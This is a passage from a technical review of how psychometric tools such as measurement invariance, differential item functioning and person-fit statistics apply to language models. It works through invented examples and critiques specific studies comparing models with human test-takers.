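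Second, the construct itself may not carry over to models. Psychologists developed the idea of personality to describe differences in how people think, feel and behave. An earlier paper, *LLMs Aren't Human* by Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), examined six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that models fully meet none of them. On this view, rewording the questionnaires can't fix them. The 244-model study supports this, because the five traits did not appear even when the items were adapted to make sense for models.

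Sühr, Dorner and their colleagues want researchers to start from how models actually differ. Anxiety might be meaningless for a model, and a trait that no person has might be useful. They also point out an advantage over psychology, since researchers can change a model's training data and check whether the score moves as the theory predicts. They don't object to benchmarks that simply rank models.

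*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) presents an early questionnaire designed for language models, with factors such as boldness, deference and responsiveness. The strongest correlation between any of its factors and a Big Five trait was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion, which the paper takes as a sign that the two questionnaires measure largely different things. But with only 25 models, none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the real overlap could be considerably larger or smaller.

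The case for new tests is strong for personality but weaker for abilities. A thermometer designed for people also works in bathwater because temperature is the same quantity in both, and some abilities may likewise be the same quantity in people and models. Comparing how well a model and a lawyer read a contract requires a test that both can take.

### Two replies

Defenders of human tests can reply that the misfit comes from how researchers gave the test. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, like Peereboom and colleagues, used models from 2023 or early 2024 and had to create variation artificially. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that when models answered as different personas, their Big Five scores were as reliable as those of American college students, with average alphas between 0.79 and 0.86, but the scores barely predicted behaviour.

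*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) offers better evidence for this reply because it tests structure as well as reliability. Zhang and Ma gave newer models varying amounts of information about real people and had the models answer a Big Five questionnaire as those people would. They checked whether the items formed the same clusters as in the human answers. Gemma 4 31B reproduced all five clusters however much information it received, and three other models did so in some conditions.

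So the missing structure isn't inevitable, but no model in that comparison reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, often stronger in the models' answers than in people's. Newer models alone may not close the gap. In the Lithuanian survey, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the latest release scored clearly below an earlier one in 5 of 10 product lines and clearly above it in none.

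Changing how the test was given also did little to remove response bias. Meyer and colleagues varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether they read its answer from the text or from its probabilities, and the order of the options. The link between reverse-keyed items and inconsistency held in all ten conditions. They suggest reversing the response scale on half the items, which nobody has yet tested.

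Personas raise a further difficulty. When a model answers as a yoga-practising vegan, its answers depend on what it has learned about such people. A good result would show that the model can imitate differences between people, which is useful for simulating surveys, but not that it has a personality of its own.

The other reply is that groups of people often fail strict tests of invariance too. Peereboom and colleagues note that personality structures regularly differ between human samples, for instance because of culture, and their own British sample had a CFI of 0.75, well below the usual cut-off. In Zhang and Ma's second study, the human answers didn't form five clean clusters either. A low CFI doesn't prove that British adults lack personality, so it can't by itself prove that GPT-4 does.

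This is a good reason not to treat the cut-offs as a test of whether a respondent is human, but the human and GPT-3.5 failures still differ. In human data, most items group as expected and a few are in the wrong place, whereas GPT-3.5's items grouped by the direction of their wording. When two groups of people differ on a handful of items, testers can remove those items and compare the rest, which doesn't work when the main difference between respondents is a bias that affects every item.

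### What counts as a sample of models

Testers would also have to calibrate a test made for AI on a sample of models. Pollsters can sample adults from a register, but no such register exists for models, and the models people use next year may have little in common with this year's sample. The paper *Position* mentions a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them derived from a few common originals.

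Models with the same ancestor are a little like siblings, and a survey of 244 people from 49 families would tell us less than a survey of 244 strangers. Statisticians can estimate how much less. If each family has n members whose answers correlate at r, the effective sample size is the actual size divided by

1 + r(n − 1)

The 244 models in the study by Zierahn and colleagues average about five per family. If r were 0.5, an invented figure, they would carry as much information as about 80 unrelated models. If r were 1, they would carry only as much as 49. Even 49 may be too high, since different families train on much of the same web text.

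Small samples rule out some tests. Standard factor analysis of a 60-item questionnaire doesn't work with 56 respondents, because they provide too little independent information about the correlations among the items. Meyer's test needs only two averages per model for each trait, so it works with a much smaller sample than factor analysis does.

Meyer and colleagues counted different sizes of the same model as separate respondents, but their main result would probably hold after a correction for this shared ancestry. If their 56 models were equivalent to only 20 independent ones, the 95% interval for their lowest correlation, +0.61, would run from about +0.23 to +0.83, still far from the negative values found in people.

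Smaller differences are more vulnerable to error. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) warn in *GYROval* that with 11 to 20 models, a statistical test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. Hou and colleagues accounted for shared ancestry among models by resampling whole families instead of single models. This is the right approach, but it makes the estimates less precise. Their 54 models came from only 23 families, and the interval for the difference in grouping between people and models ran from −0.10 to 0.37.

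## Differential item functioning between people and models

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis checks a test one item at a time, whereas measurement invariance concerns a whole scale. Testers can apply DIF analysis to any test whose answers are right or wrong. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), Scheuneman introduced the idea in 1979. She defined an item as unbiased if people of the same ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever group they belong to.

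### Comparing test-takers of equal ability

A difference in raw scores doesn't show that an item is biased, because one group may know more. The tester has to compare people and models of equal ability. Nobody can observe ability directly, so testers usually use the rest score, a test-taker's total on all the other items. If a student and a chatbot each got 15 of the other 21 questions right, the tester treats them as equally able and compares how they answered the 22nd.

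In a hypothetical example, 200 people and 100 models answer an item, and the tester divides them into a group with low rest scores and a group with high ones.

| Rest score | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72 of 180 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| High | 18 of 20 (90%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |
| Everyone | 90 of 200 (45%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

Models lead people by 20 points overall but trail them by 20 points within each group. They lead overall only because most models are in the high group, whose members usually get the item right, while most people are in the low group.

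The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the groups into a single figure. At each level k of the rest score, let A be the number of people who answer correctly and B the number who don't, let C and D be the same counts for models, and let N be the total. The common odds ratio is

α = Σ (A_k D_k / N_k) / Σ (B_k C_k / N_k)

For the invented item, this is

α = (72 × 8 / 190 + 18 × 27 / 110) / (108 × 2 / 190 + 2 × 63 / 110) = 7.45 / 2.28 ≈ 3.3

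Among test-takers with similar rest scores, the odds of a correct answer are about 3.3 times as high for people as for models. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF, and a ratio below 1 would mean the item favoured models. The usual significance test gives a p-value of about 0.046, just low enough to flag the item.

Testing organisations often convert α to another scale by computing −2.35 ln α, which here is about −2.8. Maeda and Lu (2025) explain in *Finding Words Associated with DIF* that an absolute value above 1 can count as intermediate DIF and one above 1.5 as large, subject to significance tests.

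The other common method is logistic regression. It predicts the chance of a correct answer from the rest score R and the group G, which is 0 for people and 1 for models:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, group makes no difference once we know the rest score. If only β₂ differs from zero, one group has the same advantage in log-odds at every level of ability, which is called uniform DIF. If β₃ differs from zero, the advantage changes with ability and can switch from one group to the other, which is called non-uniform DIF.

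With R set to 0 for the low group and 1 for the high group, the invented item has β₂ = −0.98 and β₃ = −0.37. The odds for models are therefore 0.38 times those for people in the low group and 0.26 times in the high group. The difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance, since there are only 10 models in one group and 20 people in the other.

An odds ratio above 1 favours people in the Mantel-Haenszel formula but favours models in this regression.

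### Students and six chatbots

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) believe they are the first to apply DIF analysis to chatbots' answers. They wanted to help teachers design tests for a time when students can ask a chatbot for the answers. They used two multiple-choice tests that included pictures and formulas. One was a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high school students had taken, and the other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with over 4,800 applicants.

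Zeinfeld and colleagues tested an older and a newer version of ChatGPT (GPT-4o and GPT-5.2), Gemini (1.5 Pro and 3 Pro) and Claude (3.5 Sonnet and 4.5 Sonnet). Each chatbot received the test as a PDF and returned a list of answers. They repeated this 20 times per chatbot in separate sessions, for a total of 120 answer sheets per test. They then randomly reduced the larger group until there was one chatbot answer sheet for every ten people, and dropped people whose rest scores fell outside the chatbots' range.

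The Mantel-Haenszel analysis sorted test-takers into at most four bands of rest score. It flagged an item if the result was significant and the odds ratio α was at least 1.5 or at most 1/1.5. The logistic regression analysis flagged an item only if group had a significant effect and the regression's fit to the answers clearly improved.

| Result | Chemistry (22 items) | Entrance exam (40 items) |
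|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | 17 | 29 |
| Flagged by logistic regression | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged by both | 10 | 10 |
| Flagged by both in the same direction | 0 | 0 |

In the last row of the table, for all 20 items that both methods flagged, one method shows an advantage for chatbots and the other an advantage for people. Zeinfeld and colleagues mention "considerable disagreement between the methods" and look for false alarms as the cause. But if the errors were random, the methods would agree about half the time, and the chance of their disagreeing on all 20 items would be about one in a million. More likely, one set of labels is reversed.

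The raw scores in chemistry suggest that the Mantel-Haenszel labels are reversed. Item 22 is labeled as favoring chatbots, but 66% of students and 24% of chatbots answered it correctly. Item 17 is labeled as favoring students, but 48% of students and 98% of chatbots answered it correctly. All 17 Mantel-Haenszel labels in chemistry contradict the raw scores, while all ten logistic regression labels agree with them.

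A matched comparison can reverse a raw one, as it does for the invented item, but a large reversal requires the groups to differ a lot in ability. Here they were close, with students averaging 71% across the chemistry items and chatbots 76%. Mistaking which group the software treated as the baseline, or reading the odds ratio in the wrong direction, would produce this pattern.

The error affects one of the paper's arguments. Zeinfeld and colleagues present chemistry items 6 and 7 as cases where chatbots do better than equally able students despite lower raw scores, and count this as a strength of DIF analysis. If the labels are reversed, the chemistry test has no such cases. Chemistry item 1, their example of the methods disagreeing, isn't on their list of items flagged by logistic regression. Reversed labels would not change which items the methods flagged, or the later analysis by chemistry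 experts, which used the labels from logistic regression.

### False alarms

To measure how often each method wrongly flags an item, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and ran the analysis again. They did this 50 times for each test. Both groups then came from the same population, so any flag was a false alarm.

The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 34 of the 40 entrance exam items at least once, and it flagged a few of them in 8% to 10% of the runs. Logistic regression produced no false positives on that exam. Zeinfeld and colleagues conclude that the Mantel-Haenszel method is too unstable to use alone.

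That judgement seems harsh. Across all items and runs, the method's false-alarm rate was about 3.4% on the entrance exam and 2.5% in chemistry, below the 5% that the significance threshold allows. At a rate of 3.4%, we would expect about 33 of 40 items to get at least one false flag in 50 runs, almost exactly the number that did. In chemistry, logistic regression raised more false alarms than the Mantel-Haenszel method, at least 31 compared with 28.

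Most of these came from three items, numbers 5, 9 and 10. Zeinfeld and colleagues found that students' answers to these items had almost no correlation with their rest scores (0.11, 0.08 and 0.04). They recommend using logistic regression only on items with a correlation of at least 0.20, the minimum test designers usually want. This is sensible, because matching test-takers on the rest score achieves little if that score barely predicts who will get the item right. The filter removes item 5, which logistic regression had flagged as favouring students.

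The three items are also very easy. In chemistry, all but one of the false alarms from logistic regression came from the six items that more than 90% of students got right. Improvement in fit is measured relative to the variation to be explained. When nearly everyone answers correctly, there is little variation, so a few chance mistakes can push an item over the threshold. Easy items may therefore need a stricter threshold even if they pass the filter.

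### What favoured each side

Two chemistry experts, one of whom leads the national team that analyses the school-leaving exam in chemistry each year, examined the items that logistic regression had flagged. They discuss four that favoured chatbots:

- **Item 12** has an option for students who wrongly believe that table salt consists of atoms instead of ions.
- **Item 16** follows a solution through several steps that change its volume and concentration.
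- **Item 17** asks about a change in mass, and students can go wrong by considering only the metal and not everything involved in the reaction.
- **Item 19** requires assigning oxidation states by a fixed procedure.

Among the questions that favoured students, items 6 and 7 use diagrams with unstated conventions, such as leaving out the water molecules in a solution. Items 14 and 15 combine a long calculation with wording that is easy to misapply. Item 14, for example, gives the volume of a mole of gas, but the student has to notice that one of the substances in the reaction is a liquid.

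The experts conclude that chatbots do well where chemistry follows formal rules, and badly with diagrams, subtle wording and calculations with many steps. This is plausible for diagrams but less so for long calculations, because item 16 also has several steps and chatbots got it right 92% of the time, compared with 43% for students. The experts also knew in advance which group each item favoured, and they did not examine unflagged items. If some of those also have diagrams or subtle wording, these features can't be the whole explanation.

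As with a keystone set, avoiding the wrong option in item 12 is better evidence that a student understands salt than that a chatbot does, because a chatbot may misunderstand salt in a way that none of the options describes.

An earlier version of *Assessment Design in the AI Era* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) describes DIF analysis as "a robust framework" for finding where people and chatbots differ. The more cautious conference version says that DIF analysis "may provide a theory-grounded framework".

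### A shift that affects every item

DIF analysis can find an item that is unusually easy for models compared with the other items. It can't tell whether all the items are too easy for them. Suppose that something other than the ability being tested, such as a shortcut, makes every item easier for models by the same amount c. In the Rasch model, an item of difficulty b then has a difficulty of b − c for a model, and

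P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^((b − c) − θ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − (θ + c)))

The second expression is the chance that a test-taker of ability θ + c would answer the original item correctly. If c is 1, a model of ability 0 does as well on every item as a person of ability 1. On an item of difficulty 0, for example, both have a 73% chance of answering correctly, although the model would have a 50% chance without the shortcut. Because the model's rest score also rises, the tester matches it with people of ability 1, finds no difference on any item and concludes that the model is as able as they are.

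*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) covers the more general case in which items differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply they separate strong from weak test-takers. It proves that, without further assumptions, no amount of data can distinguish a real difference in ability from a shift across items that is proportional to each item's discrimination.

If a model could answer reading questions without the passage, and this ability helped it about equally on every question, DIF analysis would count the benefit as reading ability.

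The method has the same weakness when it compares groups of people, but there it is usually less worrying. The tutorial *Checking Equity* describes a 20-item test of how the body regulates itself, on which men averaged 12.70 and women 11.92. Three DIF methods flagged no items, and the tutorial concludes that the score difference reflected a real difference in understanding. That follows only if nothing unrelated to the subject made all 20 items harder for women by a similar amount. This assumption may be reasonable for students who took similar courses, but we can't simply make it when comparing students with a program trained on trillions of words.

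### Contamination and matching

Contamination rarely helps equally on every item. If a model has memorised the answers to a whole test, it gains most on the hardest items, because it would have got the easy ones right anyway. Suppose it then gets 95% right at every level of difficulty. People with the same total do better than 95% on the easy items and worse on the hard ones, so DIF analysis would flag hard items as favouring models and easy items as favouring people. A tester who saw this pattern could mistake memorisation for skill at hard questions.

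*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists contamination among the irrelevant influences that analysis of single items can help to find. But contamination also distorts the rest score on which DIF analysis depends. Zeinfeld and colleagues warn that memorised answers may explain the newer chatbots' high scores and make items falsely appear to favour chatbots. Memorised answers can also cause the opposite error. Suppose a chatbot knows as much chemistry as a student who would get 12 items right, but scores 17 because it has memorised the answers to five others. On the items it hasn't memorised, the tester compares it with students who scored about 17, and it does worse than they do. Those items then seem biased against chatbots, and an expert may look for the cause in their diagrams or wording when it is actually leaked answers to other questions.

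The table gives two descriptions of how models perform on five invented items. Each number is the models' advantage on an item, on the scale of the Rasch model. The two descriptions predict exactly the same answers for every item, because the second adds 1 to the models' ability and subtracts 1 from their advantage on each item.

| Case | Description | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Extra ability of models |
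|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two leaked items | True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two leaked items | Alternative | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four leaked items | True | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four leaked items | Alternative | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The answers show only how the items compare with one another, for example that item 5 is one unit easier for models relative to item 1. To choose between the descriptions, statisticians often assume that most items have no DIF. One way to apply this assumption is to choose the description in which the absolute values of the item effects have the smallest sum. The review *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains this method with a similar example.

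With two leaked items, this rule selects the true description because its effects add up to 2, while those of the alternative add up to 3. With four leaked items, it selects the alternative, whose effects now total 1, compared with 4 for the true description. We would then conclude that models are more able than people and that item 1, the only clean item on the test, is biased against models.

### Finding anchor items

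The tester could avoid the problem if they knew in advance that certain items, called anchor items, work alike for both groups. In principle, a single anchor item is enough. If we knew that item 1 was an anchor, we could reject both alternatives in the table.

Some methods choose anchors by starting with all the items, dropping those that seem to have DIF, and repeating until the set stops changing. The published version of *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* points out that such methods implicitly assume a reasonably large set of items without DIF exists, and that the results can mislead if an anchor has DIF. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) explains that methods that work even when the tester doesn't know who belongs to which group rely on a similar assumption. According to *Anchor Point Selection*, the tester has no way to check with real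 data whether the choice of anchors was right.

It is usually plausible that most exam items work the same way for men and women. This may not be plausible for people and models, so testers would need another reason to trust their anchors. One option is to write new items that cover the same material as the published ones and keep them secret until the test. If models lead people by 1.5 units on the published items but only 0.5 on the new ones, about 1 unit of the original lead probably comes from training on the published items or similar ones. Testers could detect this even if every published item had leaked.

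The answer options of new items may still make the correct answer too easy to guess, so the tester should try the items without the passage or without the question before using them as anchors.

### High scores and repeated runs

Even with good anchors, the method needs people and models whose abilities overlap. The strongest models now get nearly everything right on many school tests. If nobody in a band of rest scores gets an item wrong, B and D are both zero, so that band adds nothing to either sum in the Mantel-Haenszel formula. Broad bands can also make items seem to favour chatbots when there is no DIF. If the top band runs from 17 to 21 correct answers, for example, most chatbots in it may have 21 and most students 17 or 18, so the tester would be comparing chatbots with weaker students.

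There can also be too few low-scoring models to compare with low-scoring people. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026), gpt-oss-120b answered 14 questions about digital skills as each of 1,300 invented Koreans. The researchers scored its answers on a scale they had calibrated with 6,245 real adults. The invented people averaged 2.72 for computer skills, while the real adults averaged 0.31. About 14% of the real adults chose the lowest answer to every question about computers, but none of the invented people did, so the lowest-scoring adults had no invented people to be matched with. The questions asked people to rate their own skills rather than testing their ability, but any DIF analysis would have the same difficulty with groups that differ in this way.

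The number of independent models is a more basic limit. Maeda and Lu say the usual requirement is hundreds or even thousands of test-takers in each group. Zeinfeld and colleagues had 120 answer sheets from only six chatbots. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that asking the same model again may reduce random error but doesn't create another independent respondent. A chatbot that always misreads a diagram adds 20 wrong answers, one on each of its answer sheets, while a student who misreads it adds only one.

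The formula for families of related models also applies to repeated runs of the same chatbot. If those runs correlated at 0.5, an invented figure, the 120 sheets would contain about as much information as 11 independent ones. The p-value of 0.046 for the invented item assumes 100 independent models and would mean very little if the 100 were 20 runs each of five chatbots.

The placebo runs could not reveal this problem, because each placebo group was 60 different people. A low false-alarm rate for 60 people doesn't show that the rate is low for repeated runs of six chatbots. The largest effects, such as the 44-point gap on item 6, are probably not false alarms, since one chatbot alone could not produce a gap that large. But they may apply only to some of the chatbots. The older versions scored much lower than the newer ones, and a pooled score of 48% on item 6 could mean that some chatbots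 nearly always got it right and others nearly always got it wrong. Zeinfeld and colleagues checked their method on the older versions alone, but they report individual items only for all six chatbots together.

Using many different models would help, though there may still be too few. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable results for single items when there were few models or when the models' abilities formed clusters, as the six chatbots' abilities did.

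Takayama and Shimizu get more information from each model by using the probability it assigns to the correct option, instead of only whether it chose that option. In their simulations, adding models scored this way improved the estimates of item difficulty more than adding models scored only as right or wrong. But many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and models that reason in writing before they answer have no single probability to use.

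### The same models in different languages

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (November 2026) avoided the problem of comparing people with models by comparing how the same models did on the same items in English and in translation. They tested 102 models on the 250 maths problems of MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU exam questions, in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

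Some languages are harder for models overall. To allow for this, Dhar and colleagues anchored the comparison on the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. They then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier in translation than expected from these anchors.

| Benchmark | Items with significant DIF relative to English | Range across languages | Average shift in difficulty |
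|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34–63% | 1.14 |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21–69% | 1.50 |

A shift of 1.14 is about as large as the effect in the invented item, which is 1.2 (the natural logarithm of 3.3). Among the flagged items on both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

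Well-made tests for people usually have far fewer such items. In Maeda and Lu's data from American school tests, 2.7% of 42,176 items favoured boys and 3.3% favoured girls by at least an intermediate amount. The comparison is loose because the item writers had worked to avoid bias, and because changing an item's language changes the item. Dhar and colleagues also count any significant shift, however small. Many of their models probably share ancestors, which makes chance differences look significant more often. Even so, the average shifts are too large for these problems to explain.

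If translation alone can shift a third to a half of the items for the same models, anchors for comparing people with models may be hard to find. A tester who gives people an exam in one language and gives a model a translation of it also can't tell whether an item's DIF comes from the model or the translation.

The anchors in this study have the usual weakness that they can't reveal a shift they all share. If every anchor became harder by the same amount in one language, their order of difficulty wouldn't change, so the shift would count as lower ability in that language. That may be acceptable here, since if every item is harder for a model in Swahili, the model arguably does have less ability in Swahili.

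### Removing or recalibrating items

The simplest repair for items with DIF is to remove them. Dhar and colleagues suggest removing or retranslating badly translated items. This is a good remedy when the cause of the DIF is unrelated to what the test measures.

Often the cause of DIF is part of what the test measures. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) advises that keeping an item may be reasonable if the extra ability it requires is part of the construct. *Checking Equity* describes a Czech medical school entrance exam in which women did better than men of equal ability on a question about childhood illnesses. Experts thought this was because women had more experience caring for children, but they kept the question because doctors need to know about these illnesses. Maeda and Lu found that many of the words associated with DIF came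 from topics the test was supposed to cover.

The diagrams in Zeinfeld and colleagues' chemistry test raise the same question. Chemists have to read diagrams, so a model that can't read them is worse at chemistry. But if the tester only wants to know how well the model reasons about chemistry in words, the diagrams are an irrelevant obstacle, which Millière and Rathkopf would call an auxiliary factor. The choice makes a large difference. This table gives average scores recalculated from the published results for each item, using the flags from logistic regression.

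| Items kept | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 71% | 76% |
| The 12 unflagged items | 73% | 85% |
| All except the 4 that favour chatbots | 77% | 73% |
| All except the 6 that favour students | 66% | 86% |

Removing every flagged item increases the chatbots' lead from 5 points to 12. Removing only the items that favour chatbots puts the students ahead. Statistics can't determine which of these comparisons is fair, because that depends on what the tester means by ability in chemistry.

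Recalibration is a less drastic repair in which the tester keeps the flagged items but gives them a separate difficulty for each group, while the anchors keep the same difficulty for both. *Adjusting for cross-cultural differences in computer-adaptive tests of quality of life* describes this procedure for questionnaires that people answer in different countries. The flagged items still help rank people against other people and models against other models, but only the anchors affect the comparison between the groups. If every anchor is one unit too easy for models, their estimated ability will still be one unit too high.

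Estimating separate difficulties also requires enough varied answers. When Song and Hong calibrated the computer questions on the model's answers alone, the calculation did not converge with all four answer options because the model had chosen the lowest option in only 16 of 9,100 answers. It converged after they merged the two lowest options, but placed scanning for malware 5.6 units above the average difficulty for computer skills and 8.7 units above the average for mobile skills. These distances are three to four times the entire range of item difficulties among people.

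## Observational comparisons: item difficulty, errors and performance outside the test

Teachers draw many conclusions from a test without formally analysing its items. They expect a pupil who solves the hard questions to solve the easy ones, treat a wrong answer as a clue to what the pupil has misunderstood, and expect a pupil with a good mark to do well outside the exam. Researchers have checked whether these inferences hold for language models mostly by observation, comparing models' answers with people's answers to the same items, or models' scores with their behaviour outside the test.

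### From hard items to easy ones

In the Rasch model, anyone with an even chance of answering one item correctly has a better than even chance on every easier item. For the same reason, an oral examiner who gets a good answer to a hard question rarely goes back to the easy ones. Skipping them is safe only if the questions that are easy for people are also easy for the test-taker.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested this with 18 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. The study used 549 questions on reading, history and economics from an American national assessment, and 504 reading questions from Cambridge exams for learners of English. It correlated the probability a model gave to each question's correct option with the share of people who had chosen that option.

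Models' confidence best matched human difficulty on the Cambridge questions at level B1, the lowest of the four levels. The correlation there ranged from 0.32 to 0.56, so a model's confidence accounts for between 10% and 31% of the variation in how hard the questions were for people. Most other correlations were weaker. On some history questions for fourth-graders, several models were more confident about the questions that pupils found harder.

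These figures probably understate the agreement across a wider range of questions. Säuberli and colleagues calculated each correlation within one grade or level, where questions differ less in difficulty than they do across grades or levels. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without working anything out first.

Across whole subjects, people and models agree better. Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, had ten models take ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam, and scored them with the official formula:

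P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As in the Rasch model, θ is ability and b is difficulty. The exam authority also estimates how sharply each question separates strong candidates from weak ones (a) and how often someone with very little ability would guess the right answer (c). Mathematics was the hardest subject for both candidates and models, and human sciences was easier for both. OpenAI's o3 got 84% of the mathematics questions and 100% of the human sciences questions right.

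A similar order of difficulty doesn't show that candidates and models found mathematics hard for the same reasons. In a larger collection of ENEM questions, 62.5% of the mathematics questions had figures, tables or other visual material, compared with 12.7% in human sciences. Taschetto and Fileto's dataset supplied text descriptions of such material, so some of the models' errors may have come from not seeing the original.

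Items can also have roughly the same order of difficulty for models as for people, even when all of them are much easier for the models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, cite a study in which difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers correlated at 0.83 with those estimated from people's answers, but the typical error was 1.90 units on items whose difficulties for people ranged only from −2 to 2.

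Suppose three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for students and −3, −2 and −1 for a model. The two sets of difficulties correlate perfectly, although each item is two units easier for the model. The examiner's shortcut would still work for this model, because it depends only on the order of difficulty. But the two-unit difference matters to anyone using the model's answers to decide which questions suit a class.

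### Patterns that give chatbots away

If chatbots solve hard items and miss easy ones, their pattern of right and wrong answers should look unusual even when their total score does not. In an invented example, two test-takers each get three of five items right. The Rasch model estimates an ability of about 0.6 for both, because the estimate depends only on the total score.

| Difficulty of item | Expected chance of success | Test-taker A | Test-taker B |
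|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 93% | Right | Wrong |
| −1 | 83% | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 65% | Right | Right |
| 1 | 40% | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | 20% | Wrong | Right |

A person-fit statistic measures how surprising such a pattern is. One common version, called outfit, compares each answer x (1 if right, 0 if wrong) with its expected chance P, and averages over the n items:

outfit = (1/n) Σ (x − P)² / (P(1 − P))

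The expected value is about 1. Test-taker A scores 0.35 and test-taker B scores 4.9. More than half of B's total comes from the mistake on the easiest item.

Sorenson and Hanson (2024) used statistics of this kind in *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams*. They gave ChatGPT nearly 1,000 questions from exams that university students had taken. Its total scores were too similar to the students' to identify it, but its pattern of right and wrong answers identified it almost every time.

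Strugatski and Alexandron (2025) took the same approach to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *Applying IRT to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses to Multiple-Choice Assessments*. Person-fit statistics separated the chatbots from the students, but how well they worked depended on how many of the answer sheets came from chatbots. This weakness is expected, because adding chatbots to the data gives their answers more influence over which items count as easy. The three chatbots also differed from one another.

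Both results are direct evidence against applying the examiner's shortcut to those chatbots. But an odd pattern of answers doesn't prove that a chatbot produced them. A student who rushes the easy questions, or who copies answers to the hard ones, would also have a high outfit statistic. The method also stops working as models improve, because a chatbot that gets everything right makes no surprising mistakes.

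### Easy questions and consistent answers

Another way to test the shortcut is to find the most difficult benchmark on which a model scores 100%, which *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) calls the model's reliability frontier. The paper proposes finding it with revised versions of existing benchmarks, including six in mathematics that range from single operations to high school problems. The frontier is a useful summary if reliability declines steadily with difficulty. If a model gets every high school problem right but gets a sum wrong, the frontier doesn't show that error, which matters to someone who uses the model for sums.

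In November 2026, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark made entirely of questions that people find easy. They tested 18 models on 544 questions, grouped into families of four closely related ones. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

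The five best models got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all four versions of a question. Each of the five gave some correct answers in every family, so they could do these kinds of task but did not always succeed. Among all 18 models, the gap between sometimes and always succeeding ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

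Part of the drop is arithmetic, since an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right gives only an 89% chance of getting four in a row right. People would also make occasional mistakes, and Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that most people can complete, which is a lower standard than never making a mistake.

We also can't infer from the scores how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They preferred failures that would look absurd.

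Even with that selection, the result is a problem for the shortcut. Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with AI's gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university students. People would take for granted that a student who won gold there could count mugs.

However, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with it than with text and symbols. For the leading models, then, it is considerably less safe to infer performance on pictures from performance on text than to infer performance on one text task from another. The benchmark provides no direct evidence on analogies, because it lists analogical reasoning as a category but includes no questions for it.

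### Predicting what students find hard

Finding a question easy is different from knowing how hard other people find it. A mathematics professor may do long division easily and still have little idea how many nine-year-olds can do it. Researchers have tested models on both, and the results are easy to confuse.

Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 ENEM questions from 1 to 10. The models didn't have to answer the questions. Brant and colleagues compared the ratings with difficulties that the exam authority had calculated from students' answers. With each model's best prompt, the rank correlation ranged from 0.10 for Llama 3 to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

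All ten models underestimated how difficult the questions were. Most models' ratings were about one point too low on average, and o3's were about three points too low, equivalent to two units on the exam's own difficulty scale. Adding a constant to every rating would correct this but leave the order of the questions unchanged. Giving every question the average rating would have produced a smaller typical error (1.19 points) than any of the models had (1.40 to 2.25), but would not have shown which questions were harder.

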